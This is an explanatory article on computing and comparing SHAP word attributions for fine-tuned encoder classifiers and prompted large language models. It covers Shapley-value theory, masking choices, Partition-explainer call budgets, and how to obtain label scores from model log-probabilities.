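# Comparing SHAP attributions from fine-tuned encoders and prompted language models on the same text classifications

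## Shapley values and the two kinds of text classifier

SHAP is a family of methods for explaining individual outputs of a machine-learning model. For a text classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, SHAP divides a label's score among the words in the text. A word with a positive value raised the score, and a word with a negative value lowered it.

In an invented example, a company sorts its customer messages with two models. A customer writes, "I asked for a refund three weeks ago and nobody has answered," and both models return the label "complaint". One is a fine-tuned encoder, a fairly small model that the company trained on its own labelled messages, and its largest SHAP value falls on "refund". The other is a prompted large language model (LLM), a general-purpose text generator that follows a written instruction, and its largest SHAP values fall on "nobody has answered".

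The difference in SHAP values may mean that the encoder responds to a keyword while the LLM responds to the situation described. It could also come from the measurement, because SHAP has to remove words and record the resulting scores, and it rarely does so in the same way for both models. A more sceptical view holds that neither set of values can show what a model relies on. This matters to the company because, if the encoder does rely on "refund", it may send "Thanks for the quick refund" to the complaints queue and miss an angry message that lacks the word.

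### From text to label

Both models are transformers, neural networks in which the representation of each word depends on the words around it. They differ in their training data and their output.

Encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa first learn general language patterns by predicting hidden words in a large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts their weights on labelled examples of one task. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, used the standard method of putting a small classification layer on top of the vector that summarises the whole text, then training the layer and the encoder together. The layer computes one number per label, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. A label such as "complaint" is only an output position. The encoder never receives the label's name or definition, so it learns which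 texts the label applies to from the training examples.

A prompted LLM, by contrast, gets no training on the task's labels, so the prompt has to describe the whole task. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) gave their LLMs a question, a list of the possible labels with short descriptions, an instruction to answer with only the label's name, and then the text. The LLM continues this prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the program treats the continuation as the label.

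An encoder therefore always returns a valid label and a probability for each of the alternatives, whereas an LLM returns text, which may not match any label. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave an unusable answer on 15.1% of posts. The later GPT-6 Luna did so on only 9 of 50,532 requests in tests by Piccolo and colleagues, so this problem may be disappearing. Researchers using an LLM still have to decide where to get the number that SHAP divides.

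### Why both are in use

*Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) compared fine-tuned BERT-style models with GPT-4 and Claude Opus on classifying sentiment, stance, emotion and party positions. The fine-tuned models were more accurate in every comparison.

The gap has since narrowed, at least on some tasks. Piccolo and colleagues sorted social-media posts from ten datasets in five languages into joy, sadness, anger and fear. They measured macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each label, then averages across labels; a perfect score is 1. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.706 with no labelled examples. A multilingual encoder fine-tuned on each dataset's own training texts scored 0.717. The same encoder scored 0.553 when fine-tuned on a different emotion dataset.

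The encoder's one-point average lead is too small to distinguish from chance, though the data are also compatible with a lead of four points. The gap between the models varied widely by dataset. The LLM led 0.854 to 0.712 on German Reddit posts, while the encoder led 0.778 to 0.563 on GoEmotions, which had by far the most training texts (about 25,000).

Prompting did less well in a broader test. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) replaced the classifiers from 24 published papers with Jev, a "decision model". Decision models, a type of product that appeared in autumn 2026, take a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each answer, without any training on the task. OpenAI's version runs on GPT-6 Luna and is as accurate as Luna itself. Jev equalled or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, including only 4 of the 38 where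 that method had been trained on the task's labels.

The main reason they give is that annotators followed conventions that the label's name does not reveal. They traced the shortfall mostly to such a convention on 18 of the 34 test sets where Jev fell short. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups. Annotators gave the label to 150 test posts, while Jev gave it to 85. A model can learn such a rule from labelled examples but not from the label's name alone. So when an encoder puts weight on a word that looks irrelevant to an outsider, it may have learned the annotators' rule or, equally, an accidental pattern in the training data, and the attribution looks the same in both cases.

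The number of labelled examples a team has often decides which kind of classifier it uses. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) compares Jev with a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a newer encoder, as the number of labelled examples grows. DeBERTa overtook Jev with 100 to 250 examples on hate speech and with 2,500 to 5,000 on one dataset of user requests. On another, it never clearly got ahead, even with the full training set.

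Cost used to be the strongest argument for encoders. At January 2026 prices, Valdes Gonzalez put the cost of a million news-topic classifications at $6 to $10 with encoders and $276 to $1,272 with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the autumn, Piccolo and colleagues were paying about $20 per million requests for GPT-6 Luna. The texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap has shrunk from around a hundredfold to about two or three times. Encoders are still faster, typically taking 0.1 to 0.2 seconds on the news topics, against 1.1 seconds for GPT-6 Luna on the emotion posts. They are also better for privacy, since a company can run them on its own machines.

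There are also many older systems. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (Sakai and Lam, 2026) reviewed 65 studies published up to the third quarter of 2024, of which 35 used fine-tuning and 17 used prompting. In *Language Models for Text Classification*, Raschka (2026) expects special-purpose classifiers to remain competitive on narrow, well-defined problems, and thinks the appeal of a decision model like Jev is its generality. A team considering a switch from one kind to the other will want to know whether the new model decides on the same grounds as the old one, and SHAP values are an obvious place to look.

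### The Shapley value

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to assess what a player can expect from a game with several players (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). It is usually used to divide a joint gain among people who contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee built the SHAP framework on it in 2017. *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods* (Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues, 2022) reviews later work, and its notation carries over to text easily.

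The players are the words. A coalition is a subset of the words that stays in the text while the others are removed. The value function, written *v*, gives each coalition a label score, which is a probability, its log-odds, or some other measure of how strongly the model favours the label. For example, the score could be the probability of "complaint" when the model receives only the words in the coalition. Choosing *v* also means choosing how to mask (remove) words, either by deleting them or by replacing them with a mask token or other words.

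For a text with *p* words, which together form the set *F*, the Shapley value of word *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the label score when word *i* joins a coalition *S* that lacks it. The fraction in front is a weight. If words are added to an empty text one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the words in *S* are already there when word *i* is added. The Shapley value is thus a word's average effect on the score over all orders in which the words could be added. Each word keeps its position in the sentence no matter when it is added.

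The refund message has 12 words, which makes 4,096 coalitions and about 479 million orders. Each word's Shapley value gives a weight of 1/12 to its effect when added to the empty text, 1/12 to its effect when added to all the other words, and 10/12 to its effects when added to the partial texts in between. Most of these partial texts are fragments like "asked refund ago nobody", which no customer would write. Since the number of coalitions doubles with every extra word, SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample.

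Shapley's reason for this particular average was that it is the only rule that meets four conditions.

Efficiency requires the Shapley values to add up to the whole effect. Mosca and colleagues set the value of the empty coalition to zero, so the values sum to the full score. But a classifier returns some probability even for an empty text. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) uses the form that fits this case, in which the values sum to the score of the full text minus the score of the empty one.

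Symmetry gives two words the same value if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither. Under the null player condition, a word that never changes the score gets zero.

Linearity means that if a company averages the probabilities of two models, each word's Shapley value for the average is the average of its two values. *llmSHAP* (2025), which applies Shapley values to LLMs, does not use this condition because it never combines games. The condition is useful for comparing two models, because subtracting the encoder's value for each word from the LLM's gives the Shapley values of the difference between the two models' scores. This holds only if both sets of values cover the same words, and it explains the difference between the models only if both value functions mask words in the same way and use the same kind of score.

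All four conditions concern only how to divide the numbers that *v* supplies, so satisfying them does not ensure that *v* describes the model's behaviour well.

### A worked example: "not good"

The Shapley values for a two-word text can be calculated by hand. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.5 for the empty text, 0.9 for "good", 0.4 for "not" and 0.1 for "not good" (the numbers are invented). The words can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half.

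| Order of adding | Effect of "good" | Effect of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |
| "not", then "good" | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.05 | −0.45 |

The values sum to −0.4, the score of the full text minus that of the empty text (0.1 − 0.5), as efficiency requires.

The value of +0.05 for "good" is the average of two large effects with opposite signs. The word raises the score by 0.4 when it stands alone and lowers it by 0.3 when "not" is there. The average is correct, but a reader who sees only +0.05 might think "good" hardly matters to this classifier.

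### Two senses of "context"

People often describe disagreements like the one over the refund message as keywords versus context. A keyword is a word associated with a label regardless of the surrounding text. "Context" is harder to define because it can mean two things.

It can mean the other words in the text, each with its own effect. Perhaps "nobody has answered" pushes the score towards "complaint" whether or not the text mentions a refund. In that case the LLM is also matching a phrase, but a longer and more sensible one than "refund".

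Context can also mean that some words change the effect of others. "Refund" might raise the complaint score when the text also mentions that nobody has answered, and lower it after "thanks for the quick". This is called an interaction, because the effect of the words together differs from the sum of their separate effects. "Not good" involves both separate effects and an interaction. "Not" lowers the score by 0.1 on its own and by 0.8 next to "good", so the interaction accounts for the additional 0.7.

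Some classifiers can use context only in the first sense. One is logistic regression on word counts, which Raschka still uses as the starting point for every text-classification problem. It adds up a fixed weight for each word, so on the log-odds scale no word can change another's effect, and the word counts are the same for "the dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog". Transformers don't have these limits. Bucher and Martini credit them with handling negation, which applies to BERT as much as to an LLM. The architecture therefore doesn't show which sense applies in the refund example, and neither does a large value on "nobody has answered", which could come from either. Mosca and colleagues consider scores for single words an oversimplification for text because words interact strongly and their contributions depend on what surrounds them.

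### Reliance, faithfulness and plausibility

A model relies on a feature if a realistic change to that feature alone changes the model's score for a label. The feature can be a word or something the text conveys, such as a company's failure to answer a customer. For example, a message might say that a customer asked for a refund and got no answer. If the complaint score drops when the refund is changed to a brochure and nothing else changes, the model relies on the refund.

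Huynh and Pham tested how much models rely on keywords when classifying Reddit posts by mental-health condition. Of the posts labelled "anxiety", 69.3% contained that word or a variant of it. After the names of the conditions were deleted from all posts, the F1 score for anxiety fell by 13.0 points for BERT and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Luna, which had seen no labelled posts. A small LLM fine-tuned on posts from the same collection lost the most, 25.4 points, so LLMs evidently can rely on keywords too. Training on posts that often name their own label is a likelier explanation for the larger losses than the type of model, but these models also differ in size and family, and Huynh and Pham offer that explanation only as an interpretation. Deleting words also leaves unnatural gaps, and F1 measures accuracy over a whole test set, so the result is good evidence of reliance on keywords in general but weak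 evidence about any one post.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Plausibility is how well it matches what people consider the reasons for the label. Most people would call the refund message a complaint because nobody answered, so the LLM's attribution is more plausible than the encoder's, but not necessarily more faithful. The encoder's attribution may be an accurate account of a crude model. If so, an explanation that highlighted "nobody has answered" would look better to the company but hide the fault it needs to fix.

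## Computing SHAP values for a fine-tuned encoder

An encoder is relatively easy to explain because it returns a probability for every label, however many words are missing from the text. Before estimating SHAP values, the analyst has to choose which number to explain, which parts of the text to treat as players, and how to mask them. The open-source SHAP library has defaults for the players and the masking, but they don't suit every text.

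### The label score

SHAP values for a classifier usually explain either the label's probability, *p*, or its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Probabilities of 0.5, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to log-odds of 0, 4.6 and 6.9. Because log-odds have no upper limit, a word can still visibly change them when the probability is close to 1 and hardly moves. The choice between probability and log-odds can therefore change which words rank highest.

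*Using custom functions and tokenizers*, an example in the SHAP documentation, uses log-odds to explain a BERT model that recognises six emotions. SHAP gives each label its own set of values. For the text "i didnt feel humiliated" and the label "sadness", the log-odds are −1.84 (a probability of about 0.14) when every word is masked and 5.63 (about 0.996) for the full text. SHAP divides the difference of 7.47 among the four words: 6.54 for "humiliated", 1.22 for "feel", −0.09 for "didnt" and −0.20 for "i".

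The negation seems to have little or no effect on the model's prediction. A SHAP value near zero can hide large effects that cancel out, as with "good" in "not good", but here the score for the full text supports this interpretation, because the model predicts "sadness" with near certainty even with "didnt" in the sentence.

### Words, word pieces or phrases

A common word is usually a single token, but a rare medical term may be several. If the user passes the encoder's own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) to the library, the tokens are the players. The emotion example uses a small custom splitter instead, so its players are whole words.

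Players can also be phrases or sentences. This takes fewer model calls (runs of the model on one version of the text) but gives coarser attributions. If "nobody has answered" is a single player in the refund message, it gets one value, which doesn't show whether "nobody" matters more than "answered".

### Masking

The simplest way to remove a word is to delete it and close the gap. Deleting "nobody" from "nobody has answered" leaves "has answered", which means nearly the opposite. The change in the score then reflects both the loss of the word and the new meaning of the remaining text.

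A mask token marks a word as present but unknown. BERT learned language by predicting words hidden behind this token, so it has had practice with such texts. If "nobody" is masked, the text leaves open whether anyone has answered. A model that learned only to continue text usually has no mask token. According to SHAP's documentation, the library then inserts "..." by default, which a generative model processes as ordinary punctuation.

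The mask token is only a partial solution, even for BERT. Pre-training hid about 15% of the tokens in a text, but a coalition can leave out nearly all of them, and fine-tuning texts normally contain no mask tokens.

The default can also apply unexpectedly to an encoder. The custom splitter in the emotion example has no mask token, so by the documented rule the library replaces words with "..." even though the model is BERT. Users can avoid this by setting the mask token themselves. They can also choose whether to merge a run of masked tokens into a single mask token, which would hide how many words are missing.

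A third option is to replace the word with other plausible words, perhaps from a language model. The text stays natural, but every substitute has its own meaning. Averaging over several substitutes reduces that problem but multiplies the number of calls.

### Permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP

Permutation sampling averages each word's effect over a sample of random orders instead of all of them. For each order, the program starts from the fully masked text and unmasks one word at a time. For the 12-word refund message, the first order takes 13 calls and each later order takes 11, because the outputs for the fully masked text and the full text can be reused. Even after one order, the effects add up to the whole difference between those two outputs, but the individual values are noisy. Halving the error takes about four times as many orders.

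Kernel SHAP turns the problem into a regression. It scores a set of coalitions and fits a simple model in which each word adds a fixed amount whenever it is present:

$$v(S) \approx v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$$

The fit has to be exact for the empty text and the full text. For all other coalitions, the regression minimises the squared error with the weights

$$\pi(S) = \frac{p-1}{\binom{p}{|S|}\,|S|\,(p-|S|)}$$

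where *p* is now the number of words. With 12 words, a coalition of one word or of eleven has 252 times the weight of a coalition of six. If the regression includes every coalition, these weights make the fitted amounts exactly equal to the Shapley values. With a sample of coalitions, the amounts are estimates.

The phrase "not good" is short enough to check the regression by hand. "Good" alone raised the score by 0.4 and "not" alone lowered it by 0.1, so attributions of +0.4 and −0.1 would fit these two coalitions best. They sum to +0.3, but the attributions must sum to −0.4 to fit the full text exactly. Because the two coalitions have equal weight, the regression subtracts 0.35 from each attribution. This gives +0.05 for "good" and −0.45 for "not", the same values as the calculation over orders.

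### The Partition explainer

For text, the library defaults to a third method, described in SHAP's notebook *Partition explainer*. The Partition explainer first builds a tree by joining neighbouring tokens into short phrases, and short phrases into longer ones, until a single branch contains the whole text. It then works down from the top and divides each branch's credit between its two halves.

The results are Owen values, which average a word's effect over only those orders in which the words of each branch stay together. According to SHAP's documentation, one advantage is that a branch's total does not depend on the model's output for fragments of that branch.

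In an invented example, an encoder receives the text "refund requested, nobody answered", and the tree joins "refund" with "requested" and "nobody" with "answered". The log-odds of "complaint" are −1 when everything is masked. "Refund" always adds 2, and "requested" has no effect. "Refund", "nobody" and "answered" together add another 1.2 when all three are present. The full text scores 2.2, so there are 3.2 points to divide among the words.

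The explainer scores each half without the other. "Refund requested" gets 1 and "nobody answered" gets −1. The left half adds 2 to the score of the masked text and 3.2 when the right half is already there, an average of 2.6. The right half adds 0 to the score of the masked text and 1.2 when the left half is already there, an average of 0.6.

Next, the explainer splits the left half, once with the right half masked and once with it present. "Refund" adds 2 when the right half is masked and 3.2 when it is present, so it gets the full 2.6, the average of the two, and "requested" gets nothing. In the right half, the two words add nothing when the left half is masked and share 1.2 equally when it is present, so each gets an average of 0.3.

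| Word | Shapley value | Owen value (12 calls) | Partition result after 4 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| requested | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| nobody | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| answered | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The Shapley and Owen values differ because of the 1.2 points that depend on three words appearing together. Shapley values split those points equally among the three words, while Owen values first split them between the two halves of the tree, which gives "refund" a larger share. The two kinds of value would be identical if no word changed another's effect.

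The full calculation uses 12 of the 16 coalitions and skips the four that take one word from each half. The share skipped grows quickly with text length. Each further level of the tree has twice as many branches, and each branch needs scores in twice as many contexts, so the number of calls per level quadruples. For a balanced tree with *p* tokens, where *p* is a power of two, the total is 2(*p*² − 1)/3 + 2 calls.

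| Length of text | All coalitions | One random order | Partition explainer, full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| 16 tokens | 65,536 | 17 | 172 |
| 512 tokens | about 10¹⁵⁴ | 513 | 174,764 |

BERT can process at most 512 tokens. Evaluating the full tree for a text of that length would take almost five hours without batching, assuming a tenth of a second per call, about the speed Valdes Gonzalez measured for encoders.

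### When the calls run out

The Partition explainer therefore has a budget of 500 calls by default. That is enough for a balanced tree of 16 tokens but not for one of 32, which needs 684. In an older release of the source code, SHAP's *_partition.py*, the explainer splits the branches with the largest effects first. When the budget runs out, any undivided credit stays on its branch, and a final step shares it equally among that branch's tokens.

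The last column of the four-word table shows the result if the calls run out after the first split. "Requested" gets 1.3, as much as "refund", although it never changes the score, so the null player condition fails. Efficiency still holds because the values add up to 3.2.

In a long text, this can spread a keyword's attribution across the tokens around it. Suppose a classifier responds only to the word "refund" in a 512-token text, and that word adds 4 to the log-odds. The correct values are 4 for "refund" and 0 for everything else. Isolating one word in a balanced tree of this size takes 1,024 calls, even if the explainer makes no calls on other branches. With the default budget, it can at best give "refund" and the token next to it about 1.95 each. With 86 calls, "refund" and seven neighbours get about 0.34 each, and the next eight tokens get about 0.16 each.

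A heat map of those values would highlight a 16-token passage, and a reader would probably conclude that the classifier had used the whole passage. If a team makes fewer calls to an LLM than to an encoder because each LLM call costs money, that difference alone could make the LLM look more sensitive to context.

According to the library's notebook, the explainer often assigns credit to whole branches, and crediting a continuous chunk makes sense for text and images. That is reasonable if the reader knows that the value belongs to the chunk, but the usual display colours every token separately.

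Runs of neighbouring tokens with exactly the same value may mean that the explainer ran out of model calls before it could separate them. A developer's debugging notes in Chinese, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, contain an example from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. In "What a great movie! if you have no taste.", "great" and "movie" both get 3.89 for the label "positive", and all six tokens from "if" to the full stop get −0.17. The notes used an older version of the library, and BERT's start and end tokens also took up places in the tree, so the calls ran out even on this short sentence. Raising the call budget helps, as does using whole words as players. For long texts, it may be more honest to show one value per branch.

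### From word pieces to words

If the players were tokens, the last step is to sum the signed values of each word's tokens. Unlike averaging, summing preserves efficiency.

Adding up the SHAP values of a word's pieces does not always give the value the word would have received as a single player. Suppose the score rises by 1 only when a two-piece word and a one-piece word are both complete. With the three pieces as players, each gets 1/3, so the two-piece word gets 2/3 instead of the 1/2 it would get if the two words were the players. A word can therefore gain credit merely because the tokenizer splits it. Owen values avoid this if the tree that groups the tokens joins the pieces of each word first. This also matters when comparing two models, because their tokenizers may split the same word differently.

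### Two studies of medical texts

*Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Zhou, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of explaining a fine-tuned encoder, BioLinkBERT, a biomedical relative of BERT. The team had trained it on 42,575 records of medical studies to recognise rigorous methods. They picked 200 texts spread evenly across the model's predicted probabilities. This sample included many hard cases, and the model's accuracy on it was 70.5%, against 87.9% on the validation set.

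The first explainer was Partition SHAP, with log-odds as the label score. The second was integrated gradients, which needs access to the model's internals. It moves the input in small steps from an empty text to the real one and adds up how sensitive the output is to each token along the way. The third was GPT-4o, used here only to explain the encoder's decisions, not to classify texts. It received the encoder's scores with each token masked in turn, chose further combinations to mask over ten rounds, and then gave every token an importance value.

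To test faithfulness, Zhou and colleagues masked the tokens with positive values one after another, starting with the largest, and measured the average fall in the predicted probability. For tokens with negative values, they measured the rise. The combined score was 0.222 for SHAP and 0.225 for integrated gradients, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-4o scored 0.025 or 0.029, depending on the prompt, and cost about a dollar per text. Its low score is odd, because it could have given a leave-one-out explanation by copying out the effects of masking single tokens. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so current ones may do better.

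SHAP and integrated gradients did equally well, but the correlation between their token values was only 0.37, even though both were applied to the same model and texts. A similarly low correlation between an encoder's attributions and an LLM's would therefore be weak evidence that the two models work differently.

SHAP used only 86 calls for a 512-token text in this study. Each split takes two calls, so SHAP could make at most 43 splits and divide the text into at most 44 pieces. On average, at least 11 or 12 neighbouring tokens therefore shared one value. SHAP's top tokens over all 200 texts were still sensible, such as "randomized", "blind", "cohort" and "pilot". Averaging probably helped, since "randomized" has different neighbours in each text. The values for a single text would be a much less reliable guide to individual words.

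In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) studied an encoder that had not been trained on the task's labels. Their DeBERTa-v3 model had been trained to judge whether one text follows from another. To classify an abstract, it scored five descriptions of each disease category and chose the category with the highest average score. On 1,000 abstracts per category, it correctly classified 74.5% to 85.7% of those in the four specific categories but only 6% of those in the "general" one.

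They then explained one correctly classified abstract from each category with five methods, including SHAP, leave-one-out and LIME. LIME fits a regression to masked texts, much like Kernel SHAP, but uses different weights. For each pair of methods, they divided the number of tokens that appeared in both top-20 lists by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.27, so two lists typically shared eight or nine tokens. SHAP and LIME agreed most, at 0.31. The overlap between SHAP and leave-one-out ranged from 0.50 on the cancer abstract to 0.06 on the general one.

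Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that explanations agree more where the model classifies better. They used only one abstract per category, which is too little to establish that but enough to show how much two methods can differ. They also don't specify which SHAP estimator they used, so it is unclear how well its 1,000 calls per text could separate the effects of individual tokens. The encoder, DeBERTa-v3, may also handle masked text less well than BERT, because it was trained to detect replaced words and so probably had less training with mask tokens.

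They also used SHAP to examine five of the model's errors on general abstracts. The model put one abstract, about the safety of outpatient lung biopsies, in the cancer category, and "biopsy" dominated its SHAP values. They read this as oversensitivity to a single word. This is plausible, but they didn't replace "biopsy" with the name of another procedure to see whether the label changed.

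## Computing SHAP values for a prompted language model

With a prompted LLM, unlike with an encoder, the analyst has to decide which words of the prompt SHAP may remove and where to get a label score.

### The instruction and the text

Suppose the company's prompt is "Is this customer message a complaint? Answer 'complaint' or 'other'", followed by the message and then "Answer:". For a comparison with the encoder, only the words of the message should be players, and the rest of the prompt should stay the same in every coalition. The encoder receives only the message, so its SHAP values cover only those words. Removing words from the instruction would also change the task, since without "complaint" the prompt no longer mentions the label whose score SHAP is dividing.

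The empty coalition is then the whole instruction with an empty message. If the instruction itself makes the model favor a label, for example by naming "complaint" first, that bias is part of the starting score and isn't attributed to any word. The instruction's wording can still affect the SHAP values of the message's words, because it affects the whole classifier. *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) had several LLMs rate 1,000 Yelp reviews from one to five stars, using five versions of the same prompt. GPT-4's average accuracy was 60%, with a standard deviation of 4 points across the versions. SHAP values therefore describe a model together with a prompt, and it is worth recomputing a few with a reworded instruction.

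What Shapley values measure depends on the choice of players. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), which studies LLMs that simulate people's choices, makes every component of the prompt a player. In one prompt about flights, four of the 49 components hold the prices and travel times. The sum of those four components' absolute Shapley values, divided by the sum for all 49, is the share of influence that comes from the content of the offer. The same calculation for a classifier would show how much the message matters compared with the instruction.

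*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) keeps the instruction and a film review fixed. The players are the example reviews in the prompt, and the empty coalition is the prompt without any examples. The values show which example pushed the LLM towards "Positive", but not how the words of the film review affected the result.

### Getting a label score

*Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes an LLM as a classifier whose labels are all the tokens it knows, about 200,000 for GPT-5. After "Answer:", the LLM assigns a probability to each of them, including "complaint" and "other". The analyst can take the probabilities of the label tokens and divide each by their sum:

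$$p(y \mid S) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{prompt with } S)}{\sum_{y' \in L} P(y' \mid \text{prompt with } S)}$$

Here *S* is the coalition and *L* is the set of labels. The result is the closest equivalent to an encoder's output, and the analyst can turn it into log-odds in the same way.

Dividing by the sum hides how likely the LLM was to answer with a label. Suppose the full message gives "complaint" a probability of 0.60 and "other" 0.20. A fragment such as "asked refund ago" gives them 0.03 and 0.01, because the LLM's most likely response is to ask what the customer means. Both coalitions get a label score of 0.75. The sum is therefore worth recording too, and the SHAP values are suspect if it is tiny for most coalitions.

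Some labels consist of several tokens. The probability of such a label is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. On the log scale this product becomes a sum, and because Shapley values are linear, the analyst can compute them for each token of the label and add them up. *TokenShapley* (2025) adds up scores for the tokens of a response in this way. However, many providers return probabilities only at the positions of the answer that the LLM wrote, which may not cover the later tokens of the other labels. Scoring only the first token is a common shortcut, but it can't separate two labels that begin with the same token, such as "non-urgent" and "non-complaint".

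If no probabilities are available, the analyst can send each coalition to the LLM several times and count how often it answers "complaint". *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) uses repeated sampling to measure the effect of replacing one token with a similar one. Two single outputs can differ by chance, so it compares a set of outputs for the original prompt with a set for the changed one.

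Repetition takes a lot of compute and still leaves noise. With 25 runs and a true probability of 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is 0.1. If the true probability is 0.99, all 25 runs will return the same label about three times out of four, so they rarely distinguish 0.99 from 0.999. The counts also depend on the temperature, which controls how randomly the LLM chooses tokens. They match the model's own probabilities only at a temperature of 1.

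Another option is to ask the LLM for a number, such as the chance from 0 to 100 that the message is a complaint. This takes one call and works with any LLM. But the number is generated text and may not match how often the LLM would choose the label. If the LLM tends to output round numbers, many words will appear to have no effect. Asking for a number also changes the prompt, so SHAP explains a slightly different classifier.

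The crudest score is 1 if the LLM returns the label and 0 if it doesn't. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* notes that this score reflects only changes in the most likely token, which makes the explanation much rougher. If removing "nobody" lowers the probability of "complaint" from 0.95 to 0.60, the score stays at 1 and misses a large effect. If removing "ago" lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49, the score drops to 0, which exaggerates a small effect near the borderline.

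### Which models return log-probabilities

APIs, the interfaces through which programs use hosted models, usually report token probabilities as logarithms (log-probabilities). These are always available from an open-weight model, which users can run themselves. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) used only open models in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, partly for this reason.

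Anthropic's Claude models don't provide token log probabilities, according to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using Claude with software written for OpenAI's models, lists both parameters for requesting them as ignored. The interface returns no error when it ignores a parameter, so a script may run normally but receive no log probabilities.

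OpenAI's GPT-5.4 supports log-probabilities only when reasoning, the text that many LLMs now write before their answer, is off. Users can turn reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the same restriction applies to these newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't supply a label score based on log-probabilities, but the other three may.

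Even a model that supports log-probabilities may return too few of them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but that requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error. GPT-5.4 later returned 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The chosen token's probability may be enough for two labels, because if "complaint" has 0.9, "other" can have at most 0.1, but it isn't enough for six emotions.

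Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*) but later withdrew them from newer models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user whose classifier depended on them reports that two preview models suddenly began rejecting requests for them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug and was told that the change was intentional and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

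A team may be unable to get good label scores from the LLM it uses. Explaining an open model instead is easier, but the results may not apply to the team's own LLM. Decision models such as Jev avoid this problem, although the team then depends on how the vendor calculates the probabilities.

### Words that raise every label

An appendix to the star-rating study shows why it is a mistake, when log-probabilities are available, to explain only the raw log-probability of "complaint" and ignore the other labels.

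Lyu and colleagues used LLaMA, an early open-weight LLM, and computed Shapley values for every token of the prompt, including the instruction, on 50 reviews. One of their prompts ends with "The review clarifies why I gave a rating of", which LLaMA has to continue with a number. The tokens at the end of the prompt had the largest Shapley values. They had expected this, since those tokens help form a grammatical sentence. A number is likely after "a rating of" regardless of what the review says.

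To correct for this, they took each token's Shapley value for a rating and subtracted its average value for the other possible ratings. Because Shapley values are linear, the result is the token's Shapley value for the difference between that rating's score and the average score of the others. Suppose that "of" raises the log-probability of all five ratings by 5, while "awful" raises the log-probability of one star by 2 and lowers each of the others by 1. For one star, the subtraction changes the value of "of" from 5 to 0 and the value of "awful" from 2 to 3.

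Keeping the instruction fixed removes the largest effects of this kind, because the last words of the prompt are no longer players. Words in the text can still have such effects. In "I can't give this place any stars", for example, the word "stars" may make every rating more likely. The normalised score above deals with this, because multiplying every label's probability by the same factor leaves the normalised probabilities unchanged.

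### TokenSHAP

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) is a method for LLMs that return only text. It starts with the LLM's response to the full prompt. For a prompt of *n* words, it creates *n* shorter prompts that each lack one word, and adds a random sample of other coalitions. It sends each of these prompts to the LLM and measures how similar the response is to the original one. A word's value is the mean similarity for the coalitions that contain it minus the mean for those that don't. The method then normalises the values.

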